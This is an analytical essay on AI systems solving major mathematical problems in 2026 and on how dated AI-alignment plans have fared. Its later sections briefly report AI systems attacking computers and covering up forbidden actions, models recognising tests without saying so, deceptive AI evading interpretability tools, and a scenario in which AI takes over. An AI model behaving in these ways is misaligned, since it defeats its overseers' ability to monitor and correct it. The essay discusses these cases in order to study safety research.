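The same is true of Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site. Only 17 people had answered it by mid-2026. The question requires the AI to work independently, and it isn't obvious that either solution qualifies. OpenAI's mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute expertise in the subject, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Riemann proof, worked on it with the company's model Claude. A median of 2035 could still be reasonable for the question as written.

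A distant deadline can also make a bad forecast look good. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) scored his own predictions about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. His 2006 forecast of a proof by 2011 was wrong, but his 2016 forecast of a proof by 2026 was right. In January 2026 he predicted a proof by 2046, and AI produced one later in 2026. He counts this last forecast as "right literally but wrong really", because he had been thinking of ten to twenty years, not seven months.

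## What happened when AI systems attacked open mathematical problems

By the spring of 2026, AI systems had solved several of the many open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but only easy ones. Some people concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open because nobody had tried them. On 16 April the mathematician Thomas Bloom responded with a list of ten serious ones. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually. An OpenAI model solved one of the ten about a month later, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues recount in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026).

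### From May to November

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points, out of n points on a flat surface, that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős arranged the points in a square grid and got slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, no arrangement could reach n^(1+ε) pairs once n was large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. In the version that mathematicians later worked out, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed ε above zero is enough to refute the conjecture.

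In July AI also settled the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial maps of a certain kind have polynomial inverses. The table lists the other main results.

| Date in 2026 | Result | What people contributed | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture refuted (OpenAI) | The question, then help with the writing | Specialists read the proof |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, with an outside force (OpenAI) | Coordination of the AI agents | Lean |
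| 20 November | Navier–Stokes, with no outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | Joint work with heavy use of AI | Lean |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Direction and some of the early ideas | Lean and several independent checkers |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic, then OpenAI) | AI wrote both proofs | Lean |

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI showed that they can if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which adds up to roughly a hundred years of work by a single agent. By contrast, one model produced the unit distance proof in one attempt.

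Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on similar problems, released their own results at almost the same time as OpenAI. These included a breakdown of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, traces their method to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explained in a post on 8 September that the method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, so that the existing flow amplifies each new one. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

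In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706 significant ones. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Quanta Magazine gives 377 and says most came from a single prompt.

Four of the seven Millennium problems were still open in early December. They were P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture in geometry, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture about certain cubic equations, and the Yang–Mills problem, which is to find a rigorous foundation for part of particle physics.

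### Testing the old rate

Six Millennium problems were open from 2003 to the middle of 2026. At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year for each, the expected number of solutions in those 23.5 years was:

6 × 23.5 × 0.01 = 1.41

Nobody solved any. The chance of such a run is e^(−1.41), or 24%, so the long wait gave little reason to doubt the estimate.

Two solutions then came within about ten weeks, or 0.2 years. For a period that short, the expected number is:

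6 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.012

Each of the six problems had a 0.2% chance of being solved in those weeks. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six, so the chance of two solutions was about 15 × 0.002² = 0.00006, or 1 in 17,000.

That figure makes the result look more surprising than it was, because the ten-week window was chosen afterward to start with one solution and end with the other. A fairer calculation starts when any one of the six problems is solved. The chance that one of the other five follows within ten weeks is 5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 1%, which is still unusual, but coincidences of that size do happen.

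At the old rate, we would expect 1.4 solutions from 2003 to December 2026. There were two, so the number of solutions doesn't refute a constant rate. The choice to start in 2003 leaves out the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers from 2002 and 2003. The evidence against a constant rate is the timing and cause of the solutions.

A forecaster could reasonably have started a new count on 20 May, when AI solved its first fairly famous problem. From then until early December, the chance of two Millennium solutions at the old rate was about 1 in 2,000. This starting date also benefits from hindsight, but much less, because a forecaster could have chosen it at the time. After 20 May, the problems stayed open for a combined total of about three years, so two solutions give a rate of about 0.67 a year for each problem. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from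 0.08 to 2.4, but even its lower end is eight times the old rate.

AI also played a large part in both solutions, and in the same months it settled many problems outside the Millennium list. The hazard rate rose because mathematicians had a new tool, and the old record contained no sign that this would happen. Even if a constant rate is accurate on average over decades, it can be badly wrong in the year when the tools change.

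Applying the new rate to the four remaining problems would be a mistake. AI may have solved the two that suited it best, in which case the others will take longer. The problems are also no longer independent, if they ever were, because their prospects all depend on how quickly AI improves at mathematics. Several could be solved close together, or none could be solved for years.

### New ideas or more search

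These solutions could mean that scaling has produced models that can have ideas, or only that models can search further than people. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who contributed to the remarks by Alon and colleagues, at first thought that OpenAI's model had proved the unit distance conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. The next day he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

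Gowers and his research group roughly measure this difference by imagining the shortest sequence of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof, written in a code that gives common hints short labels. If the sequence takes k bits, a searcher with no insight could try all 2^k possibilities. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a thousandfold increase in computing power would allow only about ten more bits. A system that regularly finds proofs with long hint sequences must therefore be choosing its hints well.

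For the unit distance problem, Gowers thinks the sequence of hints would be fairly short. The first would tell the expert to look for a counterexample, and the next to generalise Erdős's grid, whose points are the Gaussian integers (numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers). A further hint, suggested by Will Sawin, is to use a series of ever larger number systems. Each forms a regular lattice in many dimensions with a great many elements of length one, and a projection onto the plane can preserve those lengths. Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a closely related problem of Erdős, an earlier human breakthrough, would have needed a much longer sequence. He admits that he is "speculating wildly".

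Bloom explains why people had missed the counterexample. To find it, a mathematician had to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough advanced number theory to see that existing theorems would complete the disproof. Few people met all these conditions, while the model had wide knowledge and wasted time was not a concern. Much of the obstacle was that few people were willing to search in an unpromising place, though the problem had looked insight-limited. Other famous problems may be like this, and a forecaster can't easily tell which.

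The Navier–Stokes solutions also followed existing strategies. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof took one of the expected routes. They computed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. Carrying out this plan was very hard.

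The Riemann proof is the best evidence that AI can contribute ideas. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three parts. The first proves an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime numbers. The second shows that any zero to the right of the line where the hypothesis places them would eventually push the sum past that limit, so there are none. The third rules out zeros to the left, because the zeros are symmetric about the line. Most of the difficulty lies in the first part.

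For that part, Alpöge writes that he and Claude adapted a method by Stepanov, who had proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. The method uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these polynomials, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a simple example, and he guided Claude to a harder setting that resembled it. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested linking these lifts in a chain whose length grows with the square root of the length of the sum, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

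He says Claude far outpaced him near the end, in areas of mathematics he has not mastered. He also used a result OpenAI had released, in which he recognised a simpler form of Stepanov's method. The timeline Claude compiled for him starts on 6 October, and the work took about six weeks.

This account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though he denies that the two were connected. He also warns that he is partly paraphrasing Claude's summary of steps he does not yet understand. But he gave Claude much of the credit for solving the most famous problem in his field, even though he had an obvious reason to emphasise his own part.

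If his account is right, scaling and the training that went with it have produced more than faster search. Claude proposed a step that surprised an expert, although the expert had chosen the direction. It is less clear whether Claude could have found that direction alone. In May, Gowers had bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Riemann hypothesis is a strong candidate, but mathematicians can't estimate the length of its hint sequence until they know which steps were essential.

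### Why mathematics suits AI

A mathematician can check an AI system's proof with very little effort, however the system found it. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) states that mathematicians now trust this kind of check at least as much as the strictest peer review, since even the best journals have published incorrect papers.

The Riemann proof shows how much checking time a formal proof can save. Alpöge and Claude also wrote a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. A referee reading ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish it. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that compiling the Lean version took about 21 hours on a powerful rented computer. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,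 reports that one independent checker then accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof, for four reasons:

- Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
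- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Easy checking helps AI find proofs as well as confirm them, because thousands of agents can try different arguments and discard the failures without anyone reading them.

Masullo's human proof of the same hypothesis went through a much slower process. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying the 940-page draft for months when Alpöge made his announcement. According to *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), the plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft. Instead, it was posted the same day as Alpöge's announcement. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft, which remains a proposed proof.

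Lean confirms only the exact statement it is given, so people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. It also doesn't check any written version of the argument. Torres summarises an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who studies the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

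### Proved before anyone could explain it

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with almost no comments and no readable account. By Jay's figures, the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it uses, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Mathematicians knew within a day that the hypothesis was true, but Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

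Many mathematicians think this misses much of the point of solving such problems. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) used Navier–Stokes as an example. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, so a solution would hardly change what they do. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly as a source of new methods, and Tao feared that a solution written mostly by AI would use it up without supplying any. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go.

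Bloom judges an AI proof by whether mathematicians have learned something new from it. For the unit distance problem, he gives a qualified yes. The counterexample showed that deep number theory is more useful in geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

The reply to this complaint is that explanations can come later. Alon and colleagues made OpenAI's unit distance proof shorter and more general, and found that part of its argument was unnecessarily subtle. That proof was short enough for a few specialists to absorb quickly. The Riemann proof is much longer, but people and AI systems have already made progress with it. Volunteers first tried to delete unused code automatically, but found that this would remove only about 8%. Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite of about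 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short edition passed every check the next day.

Rubinstein has also written a 265-page working guide with help from three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't fully prove any of them, so a reader can follow the outline but still has to trust Lean for the hardest part. Shorter code is easier to study, but it doesn't explain why the argument works or which of its ideas would be useful elsewhere.

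For some purposes, that hardly matters, because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use the ones that depend only on what Alpöge and Claude proved. But the proof covers only the original hypothesis and one family of related functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend further, and anyone who wants to try extending it will first have to understand it.

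## Dated plans for AI alignment and what became of them

The Riemann hypothesis gave mathematicians a fixed statement to prove. People planning AI alignment have to choose the milestone as well as the date, and six plans from 2017 to 2025 show how widely their choices differ:

- In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, began looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the inside.
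- In December 2021 the researcher John Wentworth posted *The Plan* on the forum LessWrong. He has updated it roughly once a year since.
- In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The founding document is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).
- In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gave the company a goal for 2027 in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.
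- In the same month the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In one of them, developers align superintelligence in time.
- In October 2025 OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

The table compares the plans by milestone, due date, the idea the milestone still needs, who is supposed to supply that idea, and what happens if it comes late. Few of the planners named a missing idea outright, so the column for missing ideas is partly a judgment.

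| Plan | Milestone | Date | Missing idea | Who is to supply it | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | AI on foundations that people understand | None, but before others build AGI | A transparent alternative to today's machine learning | A small team of people | No fallback at first |
| *The Plan*, 2021 | AI that learns and pursues human values | About 2029, by a private estimate | A theory of agents and their concepts | Wentworth and a few others | Change strategy once AGI is 18 to 24 months away |
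| Superalignment, 2023 | Core technical problems of aligning superintelligence solved | July 2027 | A way to supervise AI smarter than its supervisors | People first, then an automated researcher | Use the findings to plan |
| Interpretability goal, 2025 | Reliable detection of most problems in a model | 2027 | A way to find and read the concepts that matter | Mostly people | Spend part of a lead over China |
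| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Aligned superintelligence | Spring 2028 | A way to train intended goals into AI | People, then the AI they have made safe | AI takes over, as in the other ending |
| Automated AI researcher, 2025 | AI that does research on its own | March 2028 | A way to know that such a system is trustworthy | OpenAI | OpenAI admits that it may miss the date |

### MIRI and Wentworth

In November 2018, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, described its new research directions. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers in small steps to improve the output, and nobody designs the resulting mechanism. MIRI wanted a different method that would be transparent from the start. Soares called the broader aim "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a problem without constantly talking nonsense. Nobody could have listed the steps to that goal, and MIRI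 gave no year for reaching it, but the work had to be finished before other developers built AGI.

MIRI kept most of the research private because it feared that the results might also help people build dangerous AI sooner, so outsiders can't tell how far it got. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon reported for the institute that progress had been limited. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in the approach to keep it as the main effort. Three years without success is weak evidence that an idea doesn't exist, since a search that takes ten years on average has a 74% chance of finding nothing in the first three. But MIRI's leaders knew what they had tried and how it had gone, which is better evidence than the elapsed time. In 2024 the institute turned to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

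Wentworth's original plan had two main steps: clear up basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that learns human values and pursues them. In 2021 he thought AGI was 10 to 15 years away and gave his plan better than even odds of working before it arrived. A year later he disclosed that his gut estimate for the plan had been about eight years, with three for the core theory and five for turning it into working methods. He had stretched the public forecast to allow for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises.

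In the 2022 update he judged that he was on schedule or slightly ahead, based on his own sense of how much remained. Metcalfe and Wiebe had found that students' judgments of this kind were nearly useless on insight problems. He also changed the second step of the plan. Instead of committing to human values as the target, he would wait until researchers could read the concepts inside a neural network and then decide what to aim it at.

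The core theory was due around the end of 2024, according to the gut estimate. Wentworth's updates for 2023 and 2024 still centred on abstraction, including whether different minds settle on the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". The conceptual stage therefore seems to have taken longer than estimated. The full eight years end in late 2029.

### Superalignment

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI and needed "scientific and technical breakthroughs". Its existing method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. People can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are, so OpenAI did not expect the method to work for superintelligence.

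OpenAI promised the new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team's first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI could then run many copies of it to do the remaining alignment work. To align the automated researcher, the team planned to develop a training method that scales, validate the resulting model, and then deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

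The first item, though listed like an engineering task, required the team to understand and control how a model extends what it has learned to tasks that nobody can supervise, and nobody knew how to do that. Leike conceded that year that nobody had an answer to the full problem and that perhaps no human alive could solve it. He thought researchers needed to solve only an easier problem, aligning the next generation of models. That still required a new idea, though a smaller one, and the plan relied on AI to solve the rest.

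In December 2023 the team published a result on the smaller problem, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. As a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves, the team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a modified training method, GPT-4 clearly outperformed the weaker model on language tasks and came close to GPT-3.5's level, but it still did worse than when it was trained on correct answers.

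In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, which dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

OpenAI has not yet missed its four-year deadline, which falls in July 2027, although the team responsible for meeting it no longer exists. The outcome is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. If the average wait for the missing idea were five years, a team would have a 55% chance of finding it in four years, but only a 15% chance in the ten months or so that this team lasted. OpenAI had warned that the research might fail, but it gave no such warning about the computing power, which it controlled.

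### The 2027 goal for interpretability

Amodei wanted something like a brain scan for AI models that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power. Most single neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A tool called a sparse autoencoder can separate the overlapping patterns into cleaner "features". Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The company had also begun to trace circuits, in which one feature activates another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin.

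Amodei's essay contains two dates. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own strong bet was that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The milestones differ a little, since the MRI has to work on even very advanced AI. Still, the 2027 date looks like a target for a team and the later range like a forecast. Suppose that a strong bet means 80% within ten years and that the hazard rate is constant. The chance of success was then about 24% by the start of 2027 and 35% by the end of it. (Amodei didn't specify which he meant.)

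He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he described interpretability as being in a race with it. If interpretability was losing, democracies could spend time on it before going further, using part of the one- or two-year lead over China that export controls on chips might give them. But even a full two-year delay from 2027 would last only until 2029, just before his range begins.

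According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the year before the update, it moved towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives more pressing reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

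Google DeepMind's team made a similar turn a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems on which they can measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including on whether the model could recognise a test, as an influence.

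Anthropic could still meet its 2027 goal after dropping full explanation, just as NASA landed on the Moon after dropping the Nova rocket. The new route has also produced a promising tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes a pattern of internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone, which it can do well only if the description carries real information about the pattern.

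Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool were better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the training rewards descriptions for being useful in rebuilding the pattern and doesn't directly reward them for being faithful. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Reliability is the difficult part of the 2027 goal, and at most 13 months remain to achieve it.

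### *AI 2027* and OpenAI's automated researcher

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company discovers in the autumn of 2027 that its best AI system is misaligned. In the successful ending, the company shuts the system down, returns to a design whose written reasoning people can follow, and brings in outside researchers. They build a series of safer models, each of which helps with the next. They solve the conceptual problem of alignment in roughly half a year and have an aligned superintelligence by the spring of 2028.

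The AI Futures Project warned readers that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and isn't a recommendation. One of its writers, Lifland (2026), has since written more bluntly in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he and his colleagues don't think the world is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. The scenario is useful for showing what would have to go right, but its date is not its writers' forecast of when alignment will be solved.

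OpenAI's target for March 2028 appears to be only a capability timeline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced it in October 2025 along with a nearer goal, an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026. He added that the company might fail completely. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the intern goal. This is some evidence that it forecasts well, though OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result.

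The 2028 target also implies an alignment timeline, because a company that hands its research to an AI system has to know that the system isn't secretly working against it. OpenAI therefore needs adequate alignment for such a system by March 2028. Under the older plan, the Superalignment team needed its automated researcher well before its July 2027 deadline, to leave time for the researcher to do its work. OpenAI now expects a general AI researcher eight months after that deadline. A system that did only alignment research might arrive sooner, but it might also arrive later, because alignment work is often hard to check.

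### Assumptions behind the dates

Someone who sets a date for solving alignment may be assuming up to five things: the missing idea exists, it will arrive in time, it will be enough, people will recognise it as correct, and AI will supply it if people don't. Modest doubts about each add up, so a planner who gives each of the first four an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold is left with a 41% chance of success.

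The missing idea may not exist, just as no derivation of Euclid's fifth postulate from the other four exists. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. MIRI's leaders lost hope in their own approach, which is different from concluding that no approach exists.

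Planners are most candid about the assumption that the research will arrive in time. Amodei wrote in 2025 that interpretability researchers might not have even five years, and Wentworth gave odds that his plan would work in time. OpenAI called its four-year goal "incredibly ambitious" but gave no probability of meeting it, so nobody will be able to score that forecast.

Anthropic could fully meet its interpretability goal without solving alignment, because finding a problem doesn't fix it, and a tool that detects most problems may miss the ones a deceptive system hides best. Amodei partly allowed for this, since he expected developers to scan a model, retrain it and scan it again. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post written partly in reply to his essay, disputes the more general hope, which its writer once shared, that interpretability offers a realistic path to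 highly reliable safeguards.

**Recognition.** Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for checking arguments that an AI system is safe. OpenAI addressed this in a footnote, which required a solution to include evidence and arguments that convince machine learning and safety researchers that the problem is solved. The other plans cover this much less, although a wrong idea can survive for years even in a field with plenty of experiments.

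The theory of superposition may be an example. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and it became the standard illustration of superposition. In October 2026 Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that he and much of the field had misread the circuit, because nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons back out. He blames most of the apparent mixing of features on flaws in the early networks and on weak tools. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its loosest measure. From preliminary audits of a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

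Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers spent years trying to untangle something that was mostly not tangled, and Amodei was mistaken in 2025 about the main obstacle. The 2027 goal would then be more likely to be met, for a reason its planners did not expect. If Cammarata is wrong, a leading specialist has rejected a correct idea that he helped establish.

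**Help from AI.** OpenAI openly assumed in 2023 that AI would help with the research, since its whole strategy was an automated researcher. The successful ending of *AI 2027* makes the same assumption just as explicitly. MIRI and Wentworth relied on people. Anthropic was already using AI to label features in 2025, but its goal did not depend on AI having the main ideas. Lifland calls the AI companies' current plans for using AI in safety research "nebulous". A company that counts on such help without describing it is in effect letting others determine when it will get the idea it lacks.

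### The developers' case

Developers can reasonably reply that they aren't waiting for any single idea. In his 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the odds of people losing control of a model aren't fixed, because they depend on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small". He had made the same point about interpretability a year earlier, arguing that every advance helps somewhat.

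If that is right, progress in alignment resembles Moore's law. OpenAI's 2023 announcement includes some of the same reasoning. OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and pointed to promising early experiments, better metrics and the chance to study many of the problems on existing models. But it also said that breakthroughs were necessary, so its plan doesn't count as one that could succeed without them.

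At least one dated safety goal supports the developers. In February 2026 Anthropic undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The system had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's public reward programme at getting past the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had "moderate confidence" and a technical path in mind, but warned that progress on a research problem may be hard to predict. It met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. A forecast of mostly engineering work should look like this, with a stated confidence and a test that people can apply afterwards. However, Anthropic applied the test itself, and the goal concerned people misusing AI rather than AI pursuing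 its own aims.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful work of the same kind will be enough for superintelligence.

A forecaster can also infer little about a date from steady progress without knowing how much work remains. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of that comparable to the triple product in fusion. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams both turned to work with quick feedback. This fits the developers' case, but it also fits the opposite view, because a team that had lost hope of finding a missing idea would probably make the same choice. Developers could strengthen their case by setting more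 goals like the one for jailbreaks, but for alignment itself, and by reporting any they miss.

### Moving the deadline

If alignment is late, developers can also delay the systems that need it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

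Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For alignment, the date that matters is when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Lifland reports that the delay postpones it by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

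Amodei announced a second measure that may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He also proposed a legally required wait, initially of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project modelled both. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. For those figures, the group generously assumed that the wait would apply from January 2027 to every small improvement in a model, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

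How much such delays help depends on what is missing. Six weeks may be plenty of time for a security team that knows which systems it has to replace. But if an idea takes five years to find on average, the chance of finding it is less than 0.2% in three days, 2.3% in six weeks, and only 8% in five months.

The time available has also shrunk. In 2025 Amodei hoped for a lead of one or two years over China, but in the passage on the training delay he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible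 and try to negotiate that agreement. Under the five-year assumption, reaching an 80% chance of finding even one missing idea would take about eight years.

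## Does alignment need new ideas, and can AI supply them?

A few extra months would help a developer that lacks labour much more than one that lacks an idea. Alignment researchers disagree about which is missing, and those who think it is an idea disagree about whether AI could come up with it.

### The argument that years matter more than people

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI during its search for transparent foundations, thinks the most important alignment research is serial, meaning that adding people doesn't shorten it in proportion. In his invented example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research, and people can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year chunks. Those 900 would take 180 researchers five years or, more realistically, 1,800 researchers ten years, if only a tenth of them do the job correctly and only half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years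 each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

The four long chunks can evidently overlap, since Soares writes that if AGI were 26 years away, losing two of those years would be fatal. Done one after another, the chunks would take 100 years, and 26 would already be too few. With overlap, four people could finish in 25 years, but adding ten thousand more could not get the work done in 24. Each chunk has a fixed minimum length, whereas the waits in the earlier calculation with four missing ideas were random, so luck could shorten them.

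Soares was arguing against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. In his example, a project that completed all 900 parallel person-years but brought AGI two years closer would do more harm than good. He similarly argues that the influx of talent some people expect in alignment once the danger is obvious would add many researcher-years but few calendar years.

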